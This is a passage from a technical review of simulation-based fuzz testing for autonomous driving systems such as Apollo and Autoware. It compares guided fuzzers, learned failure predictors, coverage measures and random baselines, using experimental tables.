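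ScenarioFuzz also found 98 failures on three types of road in Autoware, compared with 26 for SAMOTA. We can't learn much about the predictors from this comparison, because only ScenarioFuzz could add pedestrians and puddles.

### Why the correlations are low

Small changes to a scenario can reverse its outcome. In one AutoFuzz scenario, the ego vehicle turns right behind a car that hides a pedestrian. If the car ahead drives at 3 metres a second, the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian. At 4 metres a second, the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian earlier and brakes in time. At 2 metres a second, it detects them late but is moving slowly enough to stop. A model trained on only a few similar runs will probably give all three scenarios similar scores.

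The network also receives only the plan for a scenario, before the simulation runs. Wang and colleagues found that it misses failures in which the driving software leaves the planned route, because the graph contains only that route. It also misses unusual failures such as speeding or getting stuck. Because CARLA can give different results for the same scenario, even a perfect model couldn't predict every outcome.

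Finally, a yes-or-no result contains little information. A car that stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian counts as safe, and so does a car that never meets anyone. If the network gives the near miss a high score, the correlation falls, even though the near miss would be a good scenario to mutate.

### Why a weak filter can still pay

The fuzzer doesn't need an accurate prediction for every scenario. It needs failures to be more common among the few with the highest scores.

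A score that correlates only weakly with failure can still reduce the number of simulations needed to find each failure. As an idealised example, suppose the scores of failing and safe scenarios both follow bell curves of equal width, and 5 percent of scenarios fail. With a correlation of 0.30, failing scenarios score about 1.4 standard deviations higher on average. If the fuzzer simulates only the highest-scoring 3 percent, about 42 percent of its runs fail, so it finds a failure every 2.4 runs on average, instead of every 20. Even if the correlation were only 0.06, it would find one about every 12 runs.

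The measured gain was much smaller. On Autoware, 45 percent of runs failed with the map corpus alone. Starting from that rate, the same calculation gives 78 percent, but the complete ScenarioFuzz, which has both the filter and two-stage mutation, reached 53 percent. One possible reason is that the 100 mutants all take place at the same junction, so they may be harder to tell apart than scenarios from different places. Autoware also failed so often without the filter that even a perfect one could only have roughly doubled the failures per run.

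### Choosing which runs to mutate

A model can make better predictions from how the vehicles actually moved, but then the fuzzer has to simulate the scenario first. *SimADFuzz* uses a network to estimate the probability of a violation from each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and heading throughout a finished run. A second model, SDC-Scissor, uses features of the route, such as its length and the number and sharpness of its turns. The fuzzer chooses which scenarios to breed from using the network's estimate, the smallest distance and the number of distinct violations. The network doesn't reduce the
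 number of simulations needed for the scenarios it scores, because they have already been run.

Its mutations then bring traffic closer to the ego vehicle. They remove vehicles that moved less than ten metres in the run or kept moving away from the ego vehicle, and replace them with new vehicles on random routes. New pedestrians start within 20 metres of the ego vehicle. Crossover moves a vehicle into another scenario where its path would cross the ego vehicle's path.

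In three hours on InterFuser, the complete fuzzer found 24 distinct violations, compared with 14 for a version that selected and mutated scenarios randomly. If the violations were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. A version that used prediction but mutated scenarios randomly stopped making progress during the search, so prediction and the fuzzer's mutation method seem to depend on each other. In six hours, SimADFuzz found 35 violations, including four collisions, compared with 26 violations for TM-fuzzer and 18 for DriveFuzz.

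However, training the models took 1,000 additional runs of up to two minutes each, or up to 33 hours in total, which is more than five times the length of the search. A tester who fuzzes the same software for weeks has time for this, but in a single six-hour search, the other fuzzers could have used the extra time to look for failures.

### Forecasting trouble within a run

A long drive may contain only a few dangerous seconds. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that finds those seconds and simulates only them again. It starts with a run that ended safely and looks for other road users that came close to the ego vehicle or crossed its path. For those that didn't cross, it slightly varies the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn and calculates whether it could have come within two metres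 of them. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a short clip around each of the riskiest. Then it starts new simulations from the beginning of each clip, with a different model of vehicle or a new steering angle for the nearest road user.

The best version used ten-second clips, with up to four clips per run and four mutants per clip. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repeats, compared with two other ways of choosing the clips. SelfOracle uses a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary camera images, and treats a badly reproduced image as a sign of risk.

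| Driving software | Random clips | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| TransFuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |

On InterFuser, about one in twelve of Foresee's 1,116 clips led to a collision. Foresee found 40 percent of the 233 collisions found by an exhaustive search, which simulated a clip around every second of every drive. The exhaustive search took 43 days for two clip lengths and three repeats, or about a week per search on average. Foresee's clips take about nine hours at an average of 30 seconds each. On TransFuser, Foresee's lead over random clips was small.

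Foresee can also run after another fuzzer. Naziri and colleagues ran two rounds of DriveFuzz, then applied Foresee to the routes that still hadn't produced a failure. This raised the total failures found by up to 94 percent. But Foresee can give the nearest vehicle any steering angle the simulator permits, so some of the collisions may be that vehicle's fault.

### Predicting when a cheap simulator is enough

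Sorokin and colleagues predict whether a simple simulator would give the same verdict as a detailed one, rather than predicting the verdict itself. Their framework, SimFusion, runs a scenario in the simple simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80 percent, and in the detailed one otherwise. To train the predictor, they ran 592 scenarios in both. The verdicts matched for 78.5 percent of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3 percent of the FrenetiX scenarios, mostly because the scenario was safe in both simulators.

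The evaluation compared SimFusion with the detailed simulator alone and with a conventional surrogate, which skips the simulation when its prediction is clear enough. The table shows the average number of failures over six searches, after every failure was checked in the detailed simulator.

| Situation | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, pedestrian crossing (3 hours) | 76 | 164 | 247 |
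| Autoware, car cutting in (2.5 hours) | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, motorway (6 hours) | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion used the detailed simulator 31 percent less often than the detailed-only search did. But the learned predictor accounts for only part of its advantage. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a version that chose the simulator at random for each scenario, and SimFusion found only 17 percent more failures than that version on Autoware and 22 percent more on FrenetiX.

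The comparison also depends on training time, which was 7.4 hours for Autoware. Sorokin and colleagues spread that time over six searches, so a failure in the pedestrian scenario took 62 seconds to find, or 44 if training time is excluded. For a single three-hour search, the figure would be about 150 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone. SimFusion is faster once the training time is spread over two or more searches.

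It also misses some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario, 20 percent of them failed, and on the motorway 16 percent did.

### More of the same failures

A model trained on past failures gives high scores to scenarios that resemble them. It may therefore help the fuzzer find many variants of a known failure while hiding others. Sorokin and colleagues' results support this concern. They sorted the failures from all methods into clusters by distances, speeds and braking, then measured how many of the clusters each method had found:

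| Situation | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, pedestrian crossing | 60% | 11% | 94% |
| Autoware, car cutting in | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| FrenetiX, motorway | 77% | 55% | 88% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found but cut the number of clusters to less than a fifth. SimFusion avoided this loss of variety, perhaps because its model doesn't predict danger and so doesn't bias the search toward familiar failures. Still, most of its failures in that scenario fell into a few clusters.

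Suppose that five of the 50 failing candidates in the filter calculation are of a type absent from the model's training data, and the filter passes only 10 percent of these. It still passes 80 percent of the other 45 and 20 percent of the safe candidates. Finding each failure of a familiar type then takes about 6 runs instead of 22, but finding each failure of the new type takes 453 instead of 200. In general, a filter speeds up the search for a type of failure only if it passes a larger share of that type than of all candidates, which is 23 percent here. If the fuzzer simulates only three mutants in 100, the threshold is 3 percent. So the filter barely slows the search for new failures that it scores like average scenarios, but it makes those it scores as especially safe much harder to find, such as the failures to get moving that Wang and colleagues' network misses.

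Fuzzers can counteract this by also simulating scenarios whose predictions are uncertain, as SAMOTA does, or by rejecting candidates too similar to known violations, as AutoFuzz does. In AutoFuzz's left-turn tests, the two methods that rejected duplicates found only distinct violations. For the three that didn't, only 10 to 42 percent of violations were distinct, and two of those three also used models to guide the search. Violations count as distinct based only on their scenario parameters, so several can still come from the same fault.

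The other concern is that models need more training data as the number of scenario parameters grows. Sorokin and colleagues' predictor was less accurate on the larger problem. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.87 with three parameters, 0.86 with four and 0.75 in the motorway tests, which had ten or eleven. Those tests also used different software and simulators, so the number of parameters may not be the only cause. AutoFuzz's network still helped in scenarios with up to 47 parameters, after only 500 initial training runs. Those runs were far too few to learn how the car drives throughout such a space, but apparently enough to rank the candidates better than chance.

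## Reward new behaviour instead of near misses

Near-miss scores and models trained on past failures both steer the fuzzer towards failures like those it has already found. Fuzzers for ordinary programs largely avoid this problem by keeping any input that executes new code, even if it causes no crash. A driving fuzzer can likewise keep a safe run in which the car did something new. This requires a measure of coverage, meaning how much the tests have exercised so far, and researchers disagree about what it should count.

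### The dispute over code coverage

Kim and colleagues measured how much of Autoware's code DriveFuzz executed in six hours. The share quickly rose to about 32 percent and then levelled off. Some of the remaining code had no role in the test because it draws the user interface or belongs to modules that Autoware wasn't using. After coverage levelled off, the car kept reaching new parts of the map and failing, with collisions and speeding among the later failures. A fuzzer that kept only scenarios executing new code would have discarded almost all of these later scenarios.

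Wang and colleagues consider code coverage a useful sign of how thoroughly a set of scenarios exercises the software. They counted the executed lines in Autoware's perception, planning and control modules, and in the planning and control modules of Basic Agent and Behavior Agent. Their fuzzer, ScenarioFuzz, covered more lines than DriveFuzz. They attribute this to their map corpus, which makes vehicles interact more, while DriveFuzz sometimes got stuck mutating scenarios in which the car hardly drove.

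Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. Kim and colleagues tracked one fuzzer's coverage of the whole program over time, while Wang and colleagues compared two fuzzers on selected modules. Low coverage can show that the tests leave much of the planner's code unexecuted, but once the tests exercise the planner, coverage no longer distinguishes useful scenarios from useless ones.

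Neither result settles whether higher coverage leads to more faults. Kim and colleagues don't count how many of the later failures had new causes. ScenarioFuzz reached higher coverage and found more failures, but its better seeds could explain both.

The fault in which Autoware clips an obstacle while turning shows why coverage levels off so early. The software calculates the distance to an obstacle with the same lines of code wherever the obstacle is, so the first obstacle covers those lines. But the car crashes only if the obstacle is within a 66-centimetre range of positions. Coverage also can't detect missing features, which caused several of the failures DriveFuzz found, because there is no code to execute.

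### Testing the planner's own categories

Code coverage can guide testing better when the tester focuses on the code that makes decisions. According to Kim and colleagues, PlanFuzz adds physical objects to a scene, monitors which parts of the planner's code run in response, and uses this information to choose the next scene. It looks for denial-of-service faults, in which harmless objects keep the car from driving on.

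*SafePlanner* builds its scenarios from the structure of Apollo 7.0's planner, which assigns every situation to one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. Each scene has stages, which for a right turn at traffic lights are stopping, creeping forward and crossing the junction. The code allows 80 transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one, but only 30 could be tested with the simulator's maps and settings. The fuzzer combines these 30 with 32 behaviours of one nearby vehicle, such as cutting in from the front left while braking. This gave 712 seeds, including some that the developers added because they increased code coverage. However, the score that guides the search measures danger rather than coverage.

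SafePlanner found 520 failures in 20,635 runs, and its developers traced them by hand to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and the failures from those four disappeared.

One of the four involves stop signs. Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall at the stop line, and only the stop-sign scene can remove the wall. If the car fails to change lanes when its front end has already crossed the line, Apollo plans a new route and reassesses the situation. Because the car is past the line, Apollo selects the lane-following scene, so the wall stays and the car never moves again. A near-miss score would give no warning of this fault, which depends on a particular sequence of internal states. SafePlanner sets out to vary those sequences.

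The tests executed 84 percent of the functions and 63 percent of the decision outcomes in the planner, after the developers excluded code that their tests could not reach. The creeping stage of right turns at traffic lights never ran, because the simulated car always exceeded the speed above which Apollo skips it.

A nine-hour comparison supports the approach. The complete fuzzer found ten distinct faults. It found seven when random scenarios replaced the planner-based ones, seven without the genetic algorithm, and four with both changes. The differences are small, and the developers don't report repeating the comparison.

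### New ground on the map

Hu and colleagues at Baidu reward scenarios in which the car drives somewhere new. Their fuzzer divides the driving area into blocks of one metre by one metre and records which ones the car crosses. If a run adds at least one new block, the fuzzer keeps the scenario for further mutation.

In this invented example, the road consists of two strips, A and B, each four blocks long:

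| Run | Blocks the car crosses | New blocks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, A2, A3, A4 | 4 | Keep |
| 2 | A1, B2, B3, A4 | 2 | Keep |
| 3 | A1, A2, B3, B4 | 1 | Keep |
| 4 | A1, A2, B3, A4 | 0 | Discard |

The fuzzer would discard run 4 even if the car had stopped 30 centimetres from a pedestrian, because the blocks contain no information about speed, timing or other traffic.

But the measure has the advantage of increasingly steering the search towards traffic that pushes the car off its usual course. After a few runs, the car has covered the blocks on its normal path, and only a deviation can add new ones. The most interesting failure that Hu and colleagues describe fits this pattern. With one vehicle stopped ahead and another on the right, Apollo 5.0 planned to borrow the lane on the left without checking the type of line between the lanes. It drove onto a double yellow line and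 hit a traffic cone. Baidu has since fixed the error.

The experiment itself is very small. Hu and colleagues used one scene, changed only the positions of the surrounding vehicles, and gave each fuzzer 40 runs:

| Fuzzer | Collisions | Near-collisions | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory coverage | 2 | 1 | 0 m |
| AV-Fuzzer | 0 | 1 | 3.57 m |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 8.92 m |

If two methods were equally good, chance would split four risky cases 3 to 1 or more unevenly in five experiments out of eight, and three cases 3 to 0 in one out of four. Finding nothing in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the coverage-guided fuzzer's own rate was only 7.5 percent. AV-Fuzzer had less than a quarter of the runs that Li and colleagues gave it on each road, which leaves a genetic algorithm little time to evolve anything. The coverage-guided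 fuzzer covered the most blocks, but it selects for coverage. The experiment shows that the method can find real faults, but not that it finds more than the alternatives.

### New ways of driving

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) measures novelty by how the car drives instead of where. The fuzzer samples the ego vehicle's motion, such as its speed and heading, ten times a second. For each one-second window, it calculates eight statistics for each quantity, including the average, the extremes and how much the value fluctuates. K-means clustering then sorts the windows into ten groups of similar motion, so each run becomes a sequence of group labels.

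To compare two sequences, the fuzzer counts the positions at which they differ, adds the difference in length, and divides by the length of the longer one. The groups have no names, but for illustration suppose that A means accelerating, C cruising, B braking and S standing still, with one letter per second. The fuzzer has stored one run, ACCCBS:

| New run | Positions that differ | Difference in length | Distance |
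|---|---|---|---|
| ACCBBS | 1 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| ACBSSACCBS | 4 | 4 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| SACCCBS | 4 | 1 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

A run counts as new if its distance from every stored run exceeds 0.4. In the second run, the car stops on the way and sets off again, which is clearly different behaviour. The third run also counts as new, even though the car does exactly what it did in the stored run, only a second later. Cheng and colleagues wanted timing to matter. A standard measure that stretches sequences to align them would treat a car crawling behind a slow vehicle the same as a car driving normally.

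Selecting for novelty alone would fill the seed collection with unusual but harmless scenarios, so the fuzzer also keeps a safe run if it came closer to a failure than its parent did. It measures closeness by the distances to other vehicles and forbidden lines, and by whether the car ended up far from its destination. It stores failing runs separately and doesn't mutate them further, unlike DriveFuzz's released program.

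Each seed also has an "energy", which determines how often the fuzzer picks it. A seed from the initial set starts at 1 and loses 0.05 each time the fuzzer picks it, plus another 0.05 if no variant of it has ever failed. A variant that fails raises the energy by up to 0.5, and one that comes closer to failing raises it too, especially if the car behaved differently. While the energy is above 0.5, the fuzzer changes only the speeds and positions of other vehicles along their routes. At 0.5 or below, it gives some of them new routes. A seed that starts at 1 reaches 0.5 after five picks if its variants neither fail nor become more dangerous.

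### More failures or more kinds of failure

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL with perfect perception, in two junction situations and two on a straight road. They gave each method 12 hours per situation and repeated every search five times. They also removed the novelty feedback and the energy rule, one at a time. The table adds up the averages for the four situations, so it counts a type found in two situations twice. Where a printed total doesn't match its parts, the table uses the sum of the parts.

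| Method | Failures | Distinct types |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fuzzer | 243 | 28.6 |
| Without novelty feedback | 281 | 18.0 |
| Without energy | 208 | 27.2 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 157 | 21.4 |
| Random mutation | 126 | 20.2 |
| SAMOTA | 93 | 13.8 |

Novelty feedback cut the number of failures by 14 percent but raised the number of distinct types by 59 percent. Failures fell and types rose in all four situations. Without the feedback, the fuzzer produced more than twice as many failures as random mutation but fewer distinct types. This is strong evidence that a search guided only by danger keeps finding the same few weaknesses.

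Over all searches, Cheng and colleagues' fuzzer found 16 types of failure, including every type that the other tools found, compared with 12 for AV-Fuzzer and ten for random mutation. They sorted the failures into types by hand, according to what the car did and why it failed, which favours a fuzzer that rewards new behaviour by the car. But many of the types are clearly different errors. For example, Apollo treats a slow vehicle as stationary in one, fails to predict the path of a vehicle partly hidden by another in a second, and ends up in a deadlock with another vehicle in a third. However, almost two thirds of the failures the fuzzer found were runs in which Apollo didn't reach its destination in time, sometimes only because it followed a slow vehicle instead of overtaking.

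Work other than simulation took only about 1.2 of the 12 hours, compared with 5.7 for SAMOTA, which spends much of its time training and querying surrogate models. SAMOTA also ran on a different simulator and driving system from those its developers had used.

The number of behaviour types found also depends on how behaviour is defined. In one junction situation, the fuzzer found five types when it classified single moments, and seven, ten and eight when it classified windows of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. A single moment doesn't show whether a car is about to stop or overtake.

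### New activity in the neural networks

Counting executed lines of code is less useful for perception, because most of its behaviour comes from the learned weights of neural networks, so researchers have proposed counting neurons instead. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried this on Apollo 7.0 with a fuzzer called SimsV. It changes a scene by adding, removing, moving or turning pedestrians, vehicles and animals near the car. A neuron counts as covered once its average output exceeds 0.1, and SimsV keeps a changed scene if it covers neurons that the original scene did not. A second version keeps scenes that increase the number of objects Apollo fails to detect.

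The neuron-guided version had little left to find. Over 300 five-second scenes, coverage of the LiDAR network rose only from 81 to 83 percent. Recording the neurons also took so much computing time that Pham and colleagues had to slow the simulation to a fifth of real time.

The version that maximised neuron coverage produced scenes with most of the objects on the car's left, while the version that counted missed objects spread them all around the car. Pham and colleagues conclude that maximising neuron coverage does not increase the number of undetected objects, and they cite earlier research which found that higher coverage doesn't necessarily help to find bugs. They defend neuron coverage only as a way to make scenes more varied.

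SimsV found serious weaknesses in Apollo. When Apollo combined its camera and LiDAR, it typically detected vehicles in 80 percent of frames but pedestrians in only 30 percent. Longer simulations of selected scenes led to eight collisions. In one, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road, although it avoided a pedestrian of normal height in the same place. Feedback about missed objects seems better than neuron counts for finding such weaknesses, because it measures the error directly.

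### Coverage of the physical situation

Other measures describe the situation around the car. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes PhysCov as combining the vehicle's dynamics with its sensor readings to estimate a region of influence around it. PhysCov excludes anything outside that region from the comparison. Spatial measures such as S3C reduce a scene to a graph of its objects and their relative positions. Parameter coverage checks whether simulations have exercised the variables that the software's decisions depend on. This directly addresses the problem of irrelevant parameters, but the tester has to know which variables are relevant, and those differ from fault to fault.

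SCOUT itself applies a checklist from a large US study of human drivers to recordings of real drives. The checklist has 13 categories of conflict, such as rear-end conflicts or turning across another vehicle's path. People label some ten-second clips, and Yildiz and colleagues use these to train a model that processes images and text. That model labels many more clips, which they use to train a much smaller model. The small model uses data that the car's perception system has already calculated, so it can label large collections of drives with little computation.

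The result shows which kinds of conflict are rare in a collection, so a tester could generate more of them. However, a list based on human accidents has no category for mistakes that only software makes, such as Apollo's imaginary wall at a stop sign, or Autoware stopping permanently at the bottom of a steep hill because it mistakes the road ahead for an obstacle.

### Does higher coverage predict more faults?

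A direct test would compare many sets of scenarios, measuring each set's coverage and counting the distinct faults it reveals. The sets must be the same size because a larger set usually has higher coverage and reveals more faults, even if novelty contributes nothing. None of these fuzzing experiments used that design. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues comes closest, because it gave both versions equal time and changed only the feedback. Its result supports rewarding new behaviour, but not coverage in general. For lines of code and neurons, the evidence is against rewarding coverage once it is fairly high.

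The difference probably depends on what each coverage measure leaves out. Every coverage measure maps a run, which takes thousands of numbers to describe, to one of a much smaller set of categories. Two runs in the same category count as the same, however much they differ otherwise.

| What the fuzzer or tester counts | What the measure discards |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | The values that the code processes, and features that don't exist |
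| Planner scenes and transitions | Exact distances and speeds, and errors in perception |
| Blocks of road | Speed, timing and other traffic |
| Sequences of motion | What the other road users did, and why the car reacted |
| Active neurons | How strongly they respond, and in which combinations |
| Types of conflict | Exact distances and speeds, and anything not on the list |

The strongest argument for behavioural coverage is that it filters out the effect of irrelevant parameters automatically. If the sun's angle has no effect on how the car drives, changing it produces no new behaviour, and the fuzzer doesn't keep the variant. Nobody has to work out in advance which of 33 parameters matter. A measure based on the scenario's own parameters would count every new sun angle as progress.

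But behavioural coverage can also ignore differences that matter. When Autoware turns past the obstacle at the junction, it moves in much the same way whether it clears the obstacle by a few centimetres or clips it. Novelty therefore doesn't guide the fuzzer to keep adjusting the position, but the distance to the obstacle does. This is a good reason to combine the two kinds of feedback, as Cheng and colleagues do.

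Finer categories help only up to a point. Suppose a fuzzer instead divides the obstacle's possible positions along 50 metres of road into ten-metre stretches and tests each stretch once. The dangerous 66 centimetres make up 6.6 percent of one stretch, so even if everything else is right, the fuzzer has a 93 percent chance of marking that stretch as covered without seeing the crash. With one-metre stretches and the whole dangerous window inside one of them, that chance falls to 34 percent. But dividing three such parameters this finely raises the number of combinations to test from 125 to 125,000.

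## Do guided fuzzers beat random sampling and each other?

In most published comparisons of driving fuzzers, one fuzzer's developers ran the experiment and their own fuzzer won. The table shows how much the tools differ.

| Fuzzer | What it varies | Starting scenarios | Feedback | What counts as a failure | Software its developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Speeds and manoeuvres of two cars | Random manoeuvres on one chosen road | Safety potential | Collisions with vehicles | Apollo |
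| DriveFuzz | Actors, puddles, weather | Random empty routes | Driving quality score | Collisions, traffic violations, standing still | Autoware, Behavior Agent |
| AutoFuzz | Fields of a situation the tester picks | Values that a grammar permits | Predicted chance of a violation | Collisions and other violations | An end-to-end driver, Apollo |
| SAMOTA | The car's task, other vehicles, weather | Road sections the tester marks | Surrogate models for each requirement | Breaches of six requirements | Pylot |
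| BehAVExplor | Speeds, positions and routes of other vehicles | Situations the tester picks | New motion, closeness to failure | Collisions, crossing forbidden lines, not arriving | Apollo |
| scenoRITA | Every property of every actor | Random actors on lawful paths | A score for each type of failure | Collisions, speeding, straddling lanes, harsh driving | Apollo |
| ScenarioFuzz | Route, actors, puddles, weather | Places from the map | Driving quality score, predicted failure | Collisions, traffic violations, standing still | Autoware and five others |
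| SimADFuzz | Routes of all vehicles, pedestrians, weather | Random routes | Predicted violations, distance, number of violations | Collisions, traffic violations, standing still | InterFuser |

Most pairs of tools differ in what they vary and in what they count as a failure. A difference in the number of failures can therefore come from the scope of the search, the quality of the guidance, or both.

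### DriveFuzz against AV-Fuzzer

Kim and colleagues claim, based on AV-Fuzzer's source code, that its scope would cause it to miss 26 of the 34 faults that DriveFuzz found. They add that DriveFuzz produced all five crash types that AV-Fuzzer had found.

In their list of faults, eight of the 33 new ones never led to a collision, so AV-Fuzzer's collision-only oracle couldn't detect them. Behavior Agent, for example, waits forever at stop signs because its planner treats them as red lights. Most of the other missed faults cause collisions, but they need a certain route, a puddle or a fixed obstacle, none of which AV-Fuzzer varies. The argument is convincing on these points, but it doesn't show which tool would be faster at finding a fault that both can reach, such as a failure to brake for a car cutting in.

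The *SimADFuzz* experiment ran DriveFuzz and AV-Fuzzer with the same seeds and oracles, and DriveFuzz found 18 violations to AV-Fuzzer's 3. The tools' different scopes contributed to that lead. AV-Fuzzer never changes the ego vehicle's route, so its runs covered only 3 percent of the map's waypoints, compared with 14 percent for DriveFuzz and 61 percent for SimADFuzz. The experiment counted violations as distinct if they were far enough apart in time (ten seconds) or place (30 metres), so a tool that varies the route can add to its count by exposing the same weakness on another street. The tested version of AV-Fuzzer also changed the other vehicles' positions, which the original does not.

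SimADFuzz's lead over TM-Fuzzer, 35 violations to 26, is uncertain. If the violations were independent, two equally good tools would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

### Three fuzzers at one location

Wang and colleagues tested three fuzzers in the same places, which removed one source of difference between them. Each fuzzer ran against Autoware for six hours on each type of road. The last column gives the number of kinds of collision, distinguished by the paths of the car and whatever it hit.

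| Road | Fuzzer | Failures | Collisions | Stuck | Red lights | Kinds of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | AV-Fuzzer | 60 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| | ScenarioFuzz | 33 | 12 | 2 | 19 | 5 |
| | SAMOTA | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Crossroads | AV-Fuzzer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ScenarioFuzz | 25 | 8 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| | SAMOTA | 12 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| T-junction | AV-Fuzzer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
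| | ScenarioFuzz | 40 | 22 | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| | SAMOTA | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Different tools win because each can create only certain encounters. AV-Fuzzer searches for encounters in which other cars cut in front of the ego vehicle, which they can easily do on a straight road by changing speed and lane. Almost half of the 60 failures it found on that road were Autoware's usual red-light violations. Without those, AV-Fuzzer still found the most failures, with 32 against 14 and 6 for the others, though its collisions were of only two kinds.

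At the crossroads, the same manoeuvres had no effect, because AV-Fuzzer's cars started in fixed positions from which their paths never crossed the ego vehicle's. SAMOTA could give the ego vehicle different tasks, but CARLA's autopilot controlled the other vehicles and sometimes drove them in circles. ScenarioFuzz could choose from all the paths through the junction, so it could send traffic across the ego vehicle's path.

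AV-Fuzzer's count of zero at the crossroads is therefore weak evidence about its genetic algorithm. The tester chooses AV-Fuzzer's starting positions, and placing a car on the crossing road might have produced collisions. ScenarioFuzz also had the advantage of pedestrians and puddles. Wang and colleagues report only one count for each tool and road, so the smaller differences, such as 5 against 4 at the T-junction, don't show that one tool is better.

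### Random search against seven fuzzers

The least favourable result for guided fuzzing comes from *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which looked for situations where Apollo reaches its destination safely but takes a worse path than necessary. *Decictor* starts from a scenario in which Apollo takes the best path, then changes the traffic or adds traffic cones without blocking that path. In one case, two obstacles stood near the exit of a junction. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and still passable, but Apollo judged it too narrow for its 2.1-metre-wide car and took a worse path from the next lane.

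To detect such detours automatically, they divide the map into two-metre squares and compare the squares the car crosses before and after the change. The similarity is the number of squares in both paths divided by the number in at least one. If each path crosses 50 squares and they share 30, the similarity is 30/70 = 0.43. They count a similarity of 0.6 or less as a poor decision if the car completes its task.

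They tested Apollo 7.0 with perfect perception in six situations, running each method ten times for four hours per situation. The table shows the sum of the averages for the six situations. The last column includes only cases where everyone on the team agreed that the new path was worse.

| Method | Poor decisions | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Random, with Decictor's mutation rules | 35.4 | 20.9 |
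| BehAVExplor | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Random | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| SAMOTA | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| DriveFuzz | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| DeepCollision (reinforcement learning) | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| scenoRITA | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| DoppelTest (driving software in every car) | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Random search found more poor decisions than six of the seven established fuzzers, and more confirmed poor decisions than any of the seven. But these fuzzers search for dangerous situations, and runs that end in a collision don't count in this test, so a fuzzer that is better at its usual job may waste more of its runs. Cheng and colleagues concede that the comparison may be unfair. They also had to move five of the fuzzers from other simulators to Apollo's built-in one, although they say they didn't change the core algorithms.

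Random search could also place traffic cones, and the paper attributes the established tools' complete failure in the lane-following situation to their neglect of static obstacles. But that situation explains little of the overall result, because random search averaged only 0.2 poor decisions there, while nearly half of its total came from crossing a junction. BehAVExplor found more at left turns and U-turns, and DeepCollision found more at right turns, so the ranking again depended on the scene.

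Random search also took less time per scenario, at 69 seconds compared with 95 for scenoRITA and 98 for SAMOTA, which spent a third of that time on its surrogate models. In four hours, random search could therefore run about 209 scenarios and SAMOTA about 146.

The experiment is still good evidence that guidance helps when the feedback suits the target. Decictor rewards scenarios in which the car's path, speed and heading differ most from the original drive. Replacing this feedback with random selection, while keeping the same mutation rules, cut the total from 63.9 to 35.4. When Cheng and colleagues used the oracle's own similarity score as feedback, the total was 35.0, no better than with random selection. The score is probably too coarse, since a car can shift within the two-metre squares it uses without changing the result.

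The two random baselines also differ by a factor of two. Random search did much better once its mutations had to leave the original path free, even though nothing guided it towards poor decisions. A guided tool that found 25 would beat only one of them.

### AV-Fuzzer's lead over random search

AV-Fuzzer has served as a baseline in many later experiments, which makes it possible to check its original lead. *AV-FUZZER*'s result remains the usual one to cite. For instance, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) credits the tool with finding more safety violations than random fuzzing. Experiments by other teams give a less favourable picture:

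| Experiment | Software | Searches per situation | AV-Fuzzer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer's developers, 2020 | Apollo 3.5 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| BehAVExplor's developers, 2023 | Apollo 6.0 | 5 | 157 | 126 |
| Decictor's developers, 2024 | Apollo 7.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 16.7 |

These experiments used different software, situations and definitions of failure, so they are not exact replications. The last one counted poor decisions instead of dangerous ones. Developers also have little reason to carefully tune a rival tool they use as a baseline. But the experiment in the second row, which repeated every search, found a lead of only 25 percent.

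Random baselines also differ between experiments. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which tests Apollo 7.0, the baseline picks a stored seed and mutates it without feedback. Other experiments sample every value from scratch. A mutated seed may keep a dangerous arrangement of traffic that would arise only by chance when sampling from scratch, so a fuzzer that beats one baseline won't necessarily beat the other.

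### The same parameters for both methods

In *CORTEX-AVD*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) avoid these differences by using a genetic algorithm and random sampling to search the same seven parameters, including both vehicles' speeds and starting distances. They simulated six kinds of encounter between two vehicles at junctions in CARLA, with 3,000 runs per method for each kind. The genetic algorithm scored each run by whether the vehicles collided, how close they came and how fast they approached each other.

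| Type of encounter | Genetic algorithm, collisions | Random, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing against an oncoming left turn | 673 | 651 |
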